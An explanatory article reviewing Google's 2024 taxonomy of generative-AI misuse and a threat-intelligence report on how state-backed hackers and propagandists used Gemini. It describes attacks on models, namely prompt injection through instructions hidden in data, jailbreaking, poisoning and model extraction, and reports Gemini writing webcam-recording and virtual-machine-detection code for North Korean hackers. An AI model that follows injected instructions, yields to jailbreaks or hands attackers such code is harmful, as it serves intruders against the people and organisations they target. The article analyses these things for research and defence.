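# Google's research on how generative AI is misused: the 2024 taxonomy and the Gemini threat reports

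## How Google defined misuse and sorted it into tactics

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Some people use it to clone a politician's voice, run fake social media accounts or fix bugs in malicious software, and others attack the AI systems themselves. Google, which makes the Gemini models, has published two kinds of evidence on this misuse. A June 2024 study sorted press reports of misuse into categories, and a series of reports that began in January 2025 covers how hackers, propagandists and criminals use Gemini and other models.

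Marchal, Xu and colleagues wrote *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) to fill a gap in earlier work, which gave safety teams little information about what abusers actually did with AI tools. Research on how people might abuse AI, such as Miles Brundage and colleagues' well-known *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), relied mostly on foresight exercises and hypothetical scenarios. Other projects, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, recorded incidents and classified the harm. Seven months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group made much the same complaint in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), writing that most discussion of hackers and AI was theoretical and did not necessarily match what hackers were doing.

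The two efforts come from different parts of the company. Staff at Google DeepMind (Google's AI research laboratory), Jigsaw and Google.org (its charitable arm) wrote the 2024 study. The news site 404 Media calls Jigsaw a security think tank. Much of Jigsaw's work concerns misinformation. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) mentions its research with people who create misinformation, which examined their tools and tactics, and its "prebunking" videos, which warn viewers about attempts to manipulate them.

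The later reports come from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which combines Mandiant Intelligence with Google's older Threat Analysis Group. These teams used to track hackers separately, under separate names, and GTIG only started to roll out a single naming scheme in July 2026. *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) describes the scheme. For example, the Iranian group that earlier reports call APT42 is now CALANQUE ION.

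"APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, GTIG's term for government-backed hacking, including espionage and destructive attacks on computer networks. An information operation (IO) is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience, for example with a network of fake accounts.

The teams also used different sources. Marchal and colleagues relied on what journalists and other writers had reported about any company's products. For its January 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) examined Google's records of what known advanced persistent threat (APT) and information operations (IO) groups typed into Gemini. These records show misuse much more directly, but they cover only one company's assistant. By 2026, GTIG was also drawing on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

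### The definition and the data

Marchal and colleagues adapted their definition of misuse from one that Taís Fernanda Blauth and two co-authors proposed in 2022. They define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI by people or organisations to "facilitate, augment or execute actions that may cause downstream harm". The definition also covers attacks on generative AI systems. It excludes accidents, as well as harms caused by a model's own failings, such as invented facts or biased output, when no identifiable person is behind them.

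This definition is broad because the harm only has to be possible, and the person need not be malicious or break any rule. It covers a security researcher who attacks a chatbot to expose a weakness, and an artist who alters images to impair any model trained on scraped copies.

The exclusion of model errors is also harder to apply than it sounds. The taxonomy includes "shirking", where someone generates fake documentation, such as a legal filing, to save themselves work. If a lawyer files citations without knowing that the model invented them, that looks closer to the accidents that the definition excludes.

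Google's researchers drew a first set of categories from a review of academic and other literature on malicious uses, then gathered press reports to test and extend them. For this they used a proprietary "social listening" tool, which collects content from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news outlets, and set it to detect possible abuse. They also searched by hand for articles from 1 January 2023 to 5 March 2024, pairing terms such as "deepfake" or the names of models with words such as "victim", "fake" and "manipulate". After they removed duplicates and cases outside the definition, 191 cases remained. They do not name the listening tool, so an outsider could not repeat that part of the search.

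Two authors read every report independently and noted the tactics it described. They revised and added categories as patterns emerged, and settled disagreements by discussing them. When a report gave enough detail, they also recorded who was responsible, what that person wanted and whom or what they targeted.

The 2024 taxonomy paper doesn't report an agreement statistic, the usual measure of how much two coders working separately agree beyond what chance would produce. Settling labels through discussion is normal in qualitative research, but without the statistic a reader can't tell how often the coders disagreed, which matters because some categories are very similar. The researchers also developed the categories partly from the cases they then counted, so the good fit between the two is not independent evidence that the scheme would work on new cases.

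### The tactics

Marchal and colleagues define a tactic as the specific way in which someone exploits or attacks a system. Their main division is between tactics that exploit a generative AI system's capabilities and tactics that compromise the system itself. They list ten of the first kind. They count eight of the second kind in their text but list nine in their table. The full list below includes all nine.

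| Group | Tactic | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploiting capabilities:** depictions of people | Impersonation | Assumes a real person's identity and acts in their name |
| | Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness |
| | Sockpuppeting | Creates invented online personas or accounts |
| | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material with an adult's likeness |
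| | Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material depicting children |
| Depictions of other things | Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events |
| | Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission |
| | Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes it off as real |
| Use of the output | Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies a task or message |
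| | Targeting and personalisation | Tailors output to particular people |
| **Compromising systems:** the model | Prompt injection | Manipulates instructions to get unintended output |
| | Adversarial input | Makes small changes to an input so that the model errs |
| | Jailbreaking | Gets round the model's safety restrictions |
| | Model diversion | Repurposes a trained model against its developers' intent |
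| | Model extraction | Obtains the model's parameters or design |
| | Steganography | Hides messages in the model's output |
| The training data | Poisoning | Corrupts training data to change the model's behaviour |
| | Privacy compromise | Reveals private information from training data |
| | Data exfiltration | Obtains the training data itself |

One case can involve several tactics. People who run influence campaigns, for example, often combine sockpuppeting with scaling and amplification to build a botnet, a mass of automated profiles that pass for individuals.

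The tactics in the first group are the hardest to sort. To separate those that depict people, the researchers asked whether the output shows a real or an invented person, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how the abuser uses it. Impersonation shows a real person acting in real time. Appropriated likeness shows a real person at a fixed moment, as when someone altered photographs of detained Indian wrestlers to make them smile. Sockpuppeting covers invented people who act in the world, such as fake experts or activists. The taxonomy has no separate name for a still picture of an invented person who does nothing.

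The second question, about real time, is the weak one. The table's main example of impersonation is a set of automated phone calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting. Another is an audio clip in which the speaker claims to be a famous politician, but nobody can converse with a recording. The table's short definition leaves out real time and requires only that someone took on a real person's identity and acted on their behalf. The researchers seem to have applied this test in practice.

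Sexual imagery of adults and of children could in principle fall under any of these three tactics. Google's researchers gave each its own category because the harm is unusually severe and because moderators treat this material differently. Moderators have to consider the purpose of a cloned voice or a fake photograph, but sexual imagery of a child, or of an adult who did not consent, generally breaks platform rules whatever its purpose.

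The categories for attacks on the system itself are even less distinct. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*, a summary for Tech Policy Press, lists steganography and model extraction as attacks on data, while the original table lists them as attacks on the model. Steganography arguably belongs in neither category, since a person who hides a message in a model's output is using the model without compromising anything.

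Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) uses some of the same terms differently. Marchal and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate tactics. In their account, a prompt injection usually steers the model towards a bad output on a single query, while a jailbreak aims to disable its safety mechanisms entirely. In January 2025, GTIG classed jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection. It described prompt injection in general as getting a model to follow malicious instructions inside data, when it should have treated them only as data. A typical case would be an instruction hidden in an email that an assistant is summarising.

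The definitions of model extraction differ more. In the 2024 study, it means obtaining a proprietary model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose). In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it means using legitimate access to query a model systematically and then training another model on the responses, a technique called distillation. Someone could do this without learning any of the original model's parameters. Counts of extraction cases from the two sources would therefore measure different things.

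### Goals and strategies

Tactics describe what someone did. Marchal and colleagues recorded separately what the person seemed to want, and they call this an "educated guess" from the context in the press report. A case could have several goals, but they coded only the one that they took to be primary. Their list has 16 entries, including one for unclear cases, and they sort the rest by intent:

- **Adversarial:** scams and fraud, market manipulation, terrorism and extremism, cyberattacks, civil unrest, surveillance, child exploitation and abuse, hate, and harassment.
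- **Not inherently adversarial:** opinion manipulation, monetisation and profit, reach (getting a message or brand in front of more people), subversion of powerful people or institutions, and parody or satire.
- **Benevolent:** research and testing that exposes weaknesses in models.

The 2024 taxonomy lists market manipulation in the adversarial group in its table, but its text describes market manipulation as a goal that people may pursue without meaning harm.

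The placement of opinion manipulation is odder. It sits in the middle group because trying to change minds is not in itself hostile, but it includes both campaigns that use AI voices to reach voters in their own languages and fake calls that give voters misleading election information. So the intent label is a poor guide to how harmful a given case was, and the strategies are more informative.

A strategy is a recurring combination of a goal, one or more tactics, a use of AI and a target. In celebrity scam ads, for example, the goal is fraud, the tactic is impersonation, and a fake public figure promotes a bogus investment. Astroturfing, which uses a crowd of invented people to simulate grassroots support for a cause, combines the goal of opinion manipulation with the tactics of sockpuppeting and amplification. Distinguishing strategies from tactics is useful because one tactic can serve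 different goals. Non-consensual intimate imagery is used in sextortion schemes, in services that charge customers to "undress" a person in a photograph, and in the bullying of school pupils and journalists. The researchers argue that different strategies may need different remedies. That seems right here, since the abusers want a ransom in the first case, paying customers in the second and the victim's humiliation in the third.

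### One case, coded

Marchal and colleagues describe the best-known fraud in the dataset, in which a finance worker sent money to scammers after a video call with AI-generated copies of several co-workers. The victim worked in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, and sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the scammers had used fake voices and images, according to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) in Fortune.

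The fraud began with a phishing email. According to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators that the sender had posed as the chief financial officer at the firm's head office in the United Kingdom. The employee had doubts at first but put them aside. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake the scammers had made from YouTube video and audio of the real people. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

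In the study's terms, the goal is scam and fraud, which falls in the adversarial group. The target is the employee and, through the employee, the firm. The tactic is impersonation, and the strategy is a phishing scam, a category that covers impersonating a trusted person, such as a relative in distress or a senior colleague, to steal money.

Only the tactic is hard to classify. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that, according to police, the videos were pre-recorded and the fake colleagues had no dialogue with the victim. A strict reading of the real-time question would point towards appropriated likeness. Impersonation is still the better label because the fake executive gave orders in the real one's name, and the tactic depends on how the video was used, not on whether it was live. Whether the video is live does matter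 for preventing similar fraud, since a live fake might be able to answer an unexpected question, which a recording cannot do.

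## What 191 press-reported cases showed

In nearly nine in ten entries in Marchal and colleagues' data, people used AI tools for things the tools do well, such as copying a voice or writing a lot of text quickly. The rest are attacks on AI systems. The researchers also concluded that most cases took little technical skill. They published no count of cases by skill level, so this is a judgement based on the tactics they saw, but it is plausible. For example, 404 Media pointed out that nothing prevented a customer of the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs from cloning a co-worker's voice.

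The table lists the six most common tactics. An entry is one tactic that the researchers identified in one case. They counted media separately, and one use of a tactic could involve several media.

| Tactic | Entries | Share of all 249 entries | Main media (count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22.1% | Audio (28), video (21) |
| Scaling and amplification | 34 | 13.7% | Text (24), images (15) |
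| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12.4% | Text (18), images (17) |
| Falsification | 29 | 11.6% | Images (16), text (12) |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 22 | 8.8% | Images (11), video (11) |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8.0% | Images (12), text (4) |

Audio and video made up 49 of the 56 media entries for impersonation, while fake accounts mostly needed a profile picture and some text. The four tactics in the table that involve depicting people account for 128 entries, just over half of the total. Marchal and colleagues suggest this is partly because photographs and recordings of people are easy to find online. They also accept that the press may pay more attention to such cases.

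### What the abusers wanted

Opinion manipulation was the most common goal, with 26.5% of entries. In one case, a fake Vladimir Putin declared martial law after Ukrainian forces entered Russian territory. Profit came next, at 20.5%, and included sellers who mass-produced low-quality books for Amazon. Fraud made up 18.1%. Besides the $25 million video call, it included many advertisements in which fake celebrities promoted cryptocurrency schemes. Research on weaknesses in models, which also counts as misuse, made up 14.9%. Harassment made up 6.4% and often took the form of fake nude images of high school students. Cyberattacks accounted for three entries, or 1.2%.

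Marchal and colleagues' data don't seem to support their statement that most opinion-manipulation cases involved emotionally charged synthetic images of divisive subjects, such as war or economic decline. They class such images as falsification in their list of strategies, but that strategy accounts for only 14 of the 66 opinion-manipulation entries, compared with 20 for impersonation.

### Entries and cases

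These percentages are shares of the 249 entries in the underlying table, although the study describes them as shares of the 191 reported cases. Opinion manipulation accounts for 66 of the 249 entries, or 26.5%.

A case with two tactics counts twice. For example, an astroturfing campaign that uses both sockpuppeting and amplification adds two entries to opinion manipulation, while a fake phone call from a president adds one.

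Between 20 and 66 of the 191 cases, or 10% to 35%, had opinion manipulation as their goal. The exact number can't be worked out from the published figures. The upper limit is 66 because the researchers recorded one goal per case. The lower limit is 20 because impersonation alone has 20 entries and can appear only once in each case. The published 26.5% would be the correct share of cases if opinion-manipulation cases used about 1.3 tactics each on average, the same as the whole dataset.

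The order of the goals is also less certain than it looks, because the table may count some cases more than once. In the study's list of strategies, every profit or fraud scheme that involves scaling and amplification combines it with another tactic. If the reported cases did the same, the 14 scaling entries under profit and the seven under fraud all repeat cases already in the table. Without them, profit would have 37 entries and fraud 38, which reverses their order. Opinion manipulation would still lead with 61.

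The finding that most cases involved no attack on an AI system is better supported. Attacks account for 30 of the 249 entries (12%), so even if each came from a different case, 161 of the 191 cases (84%) would have involved none. Of the 30 entries, 28 were research demonstrations, including 11 prompt injections. The other two were a tool that artists use to spoil scraped copies of their images and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored output. Marchal and colleagues warn that the true number of attacks could be higher, since people may jailbreak models without anyone reporting it.

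Including the 37 research entries changes the results more. Without them, opinion manipulation rises to 31% of the remaining 212 entries, and attacks on AI systems fall below 1%.

### Deception that broke no rule

Some people in the dataset had no obvious malicious intent and didn't clearly break the AI tools' terms of service. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to fabricate favourable news stories for her campaign website. Campaign staff for an Argentine presidential candidate made images of him as a soldier in battle, and other politicians cloned their own voices to address constituents in their home languages. In February 2024, two activist groups recreated the voices of school shooting victims to press the US Congress to act on gun violence.

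If these cases are wrong, they are wrong for different reasons. The sheriff's news stories would have been just as false if a person had written them. A cloned voice may deliver an accurate message but mislead listeners about whether the politician speaks their language. Listeners may know that the shooting victims' voices are artificial, and the researchers' main concern is that the dead cannot consent.

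Marchal and colleagues worry about the combined effect of undisclosed AI material, which makes it harder to tell a real portrayal of a politician from a manufactured one, and mass-produced articles, which leave readers with more to check. People can also exploit the resulting doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". The study's example is an Indian politician who attributed scandalous audio clips to AI. But the researchers didn't measure any loss of trust or count how many of their cases complied with the rules.

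404 Media considered this the most interesting part of the study. Its reporter argued that people who flood the internet with AI content are mostly using the tools as intended, so the harm is "a feature, not a bug". If that is right, stricter enforcement of existing terms of service would miss much of the problem.

### The proposed remedies

For problems such as non-consensual intimate imagery, Marchal and colleagues point to technical safeguards, such as removing harmful material from training data and blocking requests that violate the developer's terms. But a company can block requests only on its own service, and people can run downloaded models at home. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that whenever they could identify the software behind a "nudify" tool, it was an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion.

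Scams and fake personas exploit people's trust in what they see and hear, so the Google researchers also want to prepare the public for them. They suggest extending prebunking to AI-enabled deception, and Marchal and Xu also suggest campaigns to teach people about generative AI.

The researchers see promise in software that detects AI-made media and in watermarks, which are signals in the output that identify it as artificial. They call both "far from panaceas", because abusers adapt as detection improves. Developers are also working to make output more realistic, and abusers often exploit that realism. The researchers think restrictions on particular capabilities or uses may be justified where the risk is high and other measures fall short, but they don't say which capabilities.

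Google has nonetheless invested in labelling. Marchal and Xu describe SynthID, a tool that makes AI content easier to identify, and new rules that require YouTube creators and election advertisers to disclose realistic altered or synthetic material. The rules seem best suited to undisclosed campaign material, since campaigns risk their reputations and advertising accounts by breaking them. Scammers have little reason to comply and can choose tools that add no watermark.

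### Press coverage as a measure of misuse

The counts come from press reports, so they may not show how common each kind of misuse was. A fake video of a politician only works if people see it, so journalists can find it too. A hacker who uses a chatbot to improve malicious software tries to stay hidden, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The cases include 66 of opinion manipulation and three of cyberattacks, and several readers took the counts as a measure of how common each was. TechSpot, for example, reported that AI-generated political content was "a far more likely misuse" of the technology than a cyberattack.

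Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press favours sensational incidents and that their data may under-represent covert uses, such as disguising malicious code, partly because companies may keep these private. Marchal and Xu add that the study did not compare generative AI with older methods, such as ordinary image editing, which anecdotal evidence suggested remained more common. The study therefore can't show whether AI increased the total amount of deception.

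Even widely reported abuse can be badly undercounted. A 404 Media reporter wrote about a man who sold intimate imagery on Patreon, a subscription platform, and had made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities. An article about him might add only one case to a dataset like Google's.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they searched an incident database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 12 records for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. They argue that a raw incident count mixes together how often people report a harm, how widely they use the technology and how often each use causes harm.

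Child sexual abuse material accounts for only nine entries in the Google data, but other statistics suggest how much can change outside a press dataset. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. Its analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos of this kind in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Those figures also depend on what analysts find, but a change in press interest could hardly explain the increase.

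The inferred goals are less reliable than the tactics. The recreated voices of shooting victims, for example, could reasonably be given either of two goals. The study discusses them under "reach", the goal of getting a message to more people, but its list of strategies gives a plea for gun reform by deceased victims as an example of opinion manipulation.

To fill the gaps, Marchal and colleagues propose a shared source of anonymised incident data, modelled on the aviation industry's system for pooling safety information. This could reveal incidents that companies now keep private, if those companies take part. Two years later, little like this existed. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the European Union and California required developers to report some serious AI incidents, but neither required anyone to publish the reports.

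404 Media also criticised the study for leaving out Google's own role as a major developer of these tools. The reporter's main example, Google search's AI answers telling people to eat glue, was a model error, which the study doesn't cover. The broader complaint is stronger, because the researchers say they recorded which AI tools people exploited but published no breakdown by company, so readers can't tell how many cases involved Google's products. Any breakdown would have had gaps, though. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article for TIME, reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023 in one large database.

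Other reactions were friendlier. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the study an "interesting paper" on his blog, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it. Iyer's summary, like the study, gave the percentages as shares of reported cases.

### Whether the pattern has held

The data end in early March 2024, and Marchal and colleagues call their findings a snapshot. Most of the cases involved models that accepted only text, and the researchers expected new forms of misuse once people could also prompt models with images and video.

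Li and colleagues examined 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. They identified malicious use in 198 (40%), making it the most common of 14 causes. In another 80 (16%), someone used AI where others expected human work or had not agreed to its use, a category that overlaps with Google's cases of undisclosed use. Only 19 (4%) involved a model that misbehaved because of adversarial prompting.

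That supports Google's finding that attacks on models were rare in public reports. However, Li and colleagues included accidents, such as invented legal citations, so their 40% has no equivalent in the Google data. They also allowed an incident to have several causes but reported how many incidents each cause applied to, which avoids Google's denominator problem. Both datasets depend on public reporting and probably share many events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

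The leading goal seems to have changed. Daniel Atherton edits the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars. His *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) described impersonation for profit as the largest theme among 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's records, places 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". That category is broader than Google's "scam and fraud", so the figures are not directly comparable, but the tracker also shows that the category's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

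The newest count, Atherton's August 2026 *AI Incident Roundup*, covers 148 incidents added from May to July, with 27 grouped under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual imagery. Atherton warns against reading these groups as measures of frequency. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents, for example, concern Kosovo, where Atherton had deliberately searched local news for cases that the international press had missed.

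The same roundup groups together 11 incidents involving AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. In one, Google alleged that a criminal operation had used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams. Journalists would have been unlikely to discover Gemini's role from the scam messages alone.

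## How state-backed groups used Gemini: the January 2025 report

On 29 January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, its analysis of hackers' and propagandists' Gemini prompts. Google's *AI and security* (2025) presented the analysis together with recommendations for policymakers and an essay on national security by Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs.

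### How GTIG found the prompts

GTIG started from groups it already tracked. Its analysts searched activity on Google's platforms for technical traces they knew these groups leave, such as the infrastructure they use. This led them to prompts in the Gemini web app, the browser version of the chatbot. They examined the prompts with help from language models. GTIG doesn't explain how it divided this work between analysts and models or how often the models misread a prompt.

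The main strength of this method is that the analysts know who is asking. One Chinese group, for example, wanted help with Impacket, a network protocol toolkit that people mostly use for harmless purposes. GTIG could tell the purpose was malicious only because it recognised the group.

The method also misses any group that GTIG doesn't track, and any tracked group whose account had no visible link to its other activity. It doesn't cover prompts to other companies' models or to models that hackers run on their own computers.

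GTIG saw some signs that threat actors used AI tools other than Gemini. APT43, a North Korean espionage group, visited several public chatbots and image generators, but GTIG couldn't tell what the group did with the chatbots. On criminal forums, sellers advertised FraudGPT and WormGPT, language models that supposedly had no safety restrictions. A criminal who bought one of these would have had less reason to try Gemini.

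GTIG did not publish the total number of prompts, the dates of the period it analysed or the refusal rate. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said the research took place over the course of 2024. The prompts could be older than the research.

Two months later, Google DeepMind researchers published a figure closer to a total. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks that GTIG had catalogued. The paper doesn't define an instance or give the number that came from Gemini. Its examples include brainstorming ideas for a PR campaign, which GTIG had attributed to a Russian influence operation, so the 12,000 probably aren't all hacking requests.

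### Who used Gemini

Hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, but GTIG describes only those from four.

| Country | Hacking groups | What they mainly wanted | Influence groups | What they mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Research on defence organisations and known software flaws, phishing material | 8 | Writing, rewriting and translating content |
| China | More than 20 | Scripting, troubleshooting, deeper access to networks | 3 | General research, especially on the US and Taiwan |
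| North Korea | 9 | Research on targets, help with malware, jobs abroad | None reported | – |
| Russia | 3 | Rewriting existing malware and adding encryption | 4 | General research, drafting, translation |

The headline figure in SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* covers only the hacking groups in these four countries. The real total must be higher. It would be about 60 if each of the other countries had just one group.

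Iranian groups used Gemini the most, for both hacking and influence campaigns. APT42, an Iranian espionage group, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use, and Iranian influence groups wrote three quarters of all influence-related prompts. China had about twice as many hacking groups as Iran, but they used Gemini less.

The amount of use is also a poor measure of harm. Many prompts from Iranian influence operations were requests for proofreading, synonyms or catchier headlines. One useful answer to a hacker already inside a government network could do more damage than hundreds of answers to such requests.

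GTIG's account of APT42 is a little inconsistent. It says the group's Gemini activity focused on phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), and APT42 did research individual defence experts and tailor messages to a US defence organisation. But GTIG also reports that most of the group's effort went into publicly known software vulnerabilities. APT42 also wanted training material on how "red teams" (security testers who play the attacker) can use AI. GTIG took this as a sign that the group was studying AI's offensive uses.

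### Why Russian groups used it so little

Only three Russian hacking groups appeared in the records, and most of their activity looked benign. GTIG offers three possible reasons why so few appeared. Russian hackers may have avoided Western platforms because they expected monitoring. They may also have used Russian models or run models on their own machines, or preferred other Western models.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Russian influence groups asked Gemini about tools for building chatbots and for working with language models, which GTIG thinks may reflect an interest in AI on infrastructure they control. Russian propagandists were clearly using language models somewhere, because an operation called CopyCop ran fake news sites where some stories still contained traces of an instruction to rewrite a genuine article with a political slant.

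A fourth possibility is that Russian hackers did use Gemini through accounts that GTIG couldn't connect to them. The records can't rule this out, so low observed use isn't good evidence that they had little interest in AI.

### Help at each stage of an attack

GTIG sorted the hackers' requests by the stages of an attack. The scheme resembles the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that Rodriguez and colleagues also use. It has seven stages:

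1. Reconnaissance is learning about the target. Iranian groups researched defence experts, and Chinese groups researched the US military, its IT suppliers and public information about US intelligence personnel. North Korean groups looked into companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries.
2. Weaponisation is preparing the malicious software. Hackers wanted to convert existing malware to other programming languages, encrypt data and record from a victim's webcam.
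3. Delivery is getting an attack to the victim. Requests covered phishing techniques and messages for particular targets.
4. Exploitation is using a weakness to get in. Hackers asked about publicly reported flaws, including some in internet-connected devices, and one group wanted help taking apart a security product.
5. Installation is establishing a lasting presence. One Chinese group wanted to put an add-in for an email program on every computer in a network without anyone noticing.
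6. Command and control is directing the compromised machines from outside. The requests at this stage included reading a computer's activity logs remotely and finding the administrators' machines.
7. Actions on objectives are whatever the attacker came to do. Here, hackers wanted to copy emails out of accounts and move large files to online storage.

Some of the reconnaissance was clearly connected to real attacks. One North Korean group asked Gemini about organisations it had previously tried to hack, in campaigns that Google had detected and disrupted. For most requests, GTIG doesn't report whether an attack followed.

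Many of the requests would be normal in an IT department, and GTIG compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. It classified questions about garbled Chinese characters and the security of web logins as "command and control", although neither has much to do with directing compromised machines. The list shows that hackers consulted Gemini throughout their work, but not how much any stage depended on the answers, which GTIG often leaves out.

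### North Korean job seekers

The most ordinary requests in the report came from a North Korean group that wanted cover letters, average salaries for particular jobs and information about openings on LinkedIn. GTIG accepts that any job seeker might ask for these things, but because of who was asking, it judged that the requests were probably part of a long-running fraud. In this fraud, North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send the wages to their government. It involved thousands of workers and had affected hundreds of US companies.

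These workers used several AI tools, including Gemini. They had accounts with a company that hires people to train AI models and with two writing assistants, which may have helped those who weren't fluent in English. One suspected worker's profile photo resembled several pictures on the internet, which suggested that someone had made it with image-editing software.

*DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) describes a worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024 and used some of them to vouch for others. AI could help produce the consistent paperwork that so many personas require, but Collier doesn't report whether this worker used it. The scheme also depends on things a chatbot can't supply, such as false passports and people willing to receive company laptops.

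The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts revenue from North Korean IT worker fraud at nearly $800 million in 2024, while Fortune (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. Neither figure separates out AI's contribution.

By 2026, the workers were using AI for more than cover letters. Fortune reports that Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks had seen AI convert a North Korean accent into an American-sounding one during live job interviews. Yet the workers still rely heavily on people. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), they pay Americans to appear on camera and hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible. They would have little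 reason to pay for those applications if AI had made applying nearly free.

These helpers also make the workers' use of AI harder to trace. In 2025, the FBI said that people in the United States had helped the workers buy AI models, among other things. GTIG would have more trouble linking an account to North Korea if an American had bought it.

### DRAGONBRIDGE

DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China network also known as Spamouflage Dragon, is the most prolific influence operation that GTIG tracks. It accounted for about three quarters of China-linked influence activity on Gemini. The network mostly used Gemini to research subjects such as the features of social media platforms and politics in the United States and Taiwan. It asked for articles in only a handful of cases.

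DRAGONBRIDGE's best-known AI content came from tools other than Gemini. By 2022, the network was using a commercial service to make videos with AI-generated news presenters. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) describes a much bigger campaign before Taiwan's election in January 2024, in which the network posted thousands of YouTube videos and comments promoting a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Some of the AI presenters looked real at first glance, while others were obviously animated. Almost no genuine users engaged with the campaign.

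Google disabled more than 57,000 DRAGONBRIDGE channels on YouTube in 2023, and 80% of them had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos it suspended, 30% had no views. Most of the engagement that videos did receive came from other DRAGONBRIDGE accounts. Butler concludes that AI-generated videos and images had not significantly increased engagement from real viewers, and GTIG repeated this conclusion in January 2025.

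These figures measure how many people a campaign reached, which Marchal and colleagues' counts do not. DRAGONBRIDGE produced an enormous amount of content but reached almost nobody.

However, Google could count only the channels it caught, and removing a channel stops it from gaining viewers. More convincing channels might have lasted longer. Google's Mandiant analysts also found a small set of DRAGONBRIDGE accounts on other platforms, mainly X, that attracted apparently genuine users. These accounts posed as US residents, copied real people's posts and used some AI images. Because they combined these tactics, it isn't clear whether the AI images helped.

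### Productivity gains without novel capabilities

GTIG concluded that hackers and propagandists were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It also found that Gemini's safety measures had held. There is fairly good evidence that, in the prompts Google examined, these groups did nothing strikingly new with Gemini. The evidence is weaker on why they didn't and on how useful the ordinary help was to them.

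GTIG saw only a handful of jailbreak attempts, all using publicly available material, and reports that they all failed. One hacker asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic and gave up when Gemini refused. This shows that Gemini could resist low-effort attempts, but GTIG reports no original or persistent ones, which would have been a better test.

Gemini did help with some of the coding. The same hacker also asked for a routine file conversion, and Gemini wrote the code but refused to provide it in a second programming language. It gave a North Korean group several versions of a program that records from a webcam. In response to another North Korean request, it wrote short pieces of code that check whether a program is running on a virtual machine. Malware often makes this check because security analysts use virtual machines to study it.

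In a passage about attempts to abuse Google's own products, GTIG writes that Gemini produced nothing that "could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". TechTarget quotes this as though it applied to the whole report. That broader claim is hard to believe, since the webcam code and the virtual machine checks both look useful to an attacker. Alex Delamotte of the security company SentinelOne told TechTarget that hackers have many opportunities to speed up their work with code that isn't inherently malicious and doesn't break any safety rules.

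In a later summary, GTIG credited Gemini's safeguards with preventing more disruptive use, but the January report doesn't establish that. The hackers may not have asked for anything more disruptive, or Gemini may not have been capable of providing it. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. If they were right, there was little breakthrough help for the safeguards to block. But they limited the model to 30 steps per challenge and tested it without a human partner, so a skilled hacker might have achieved more with it.

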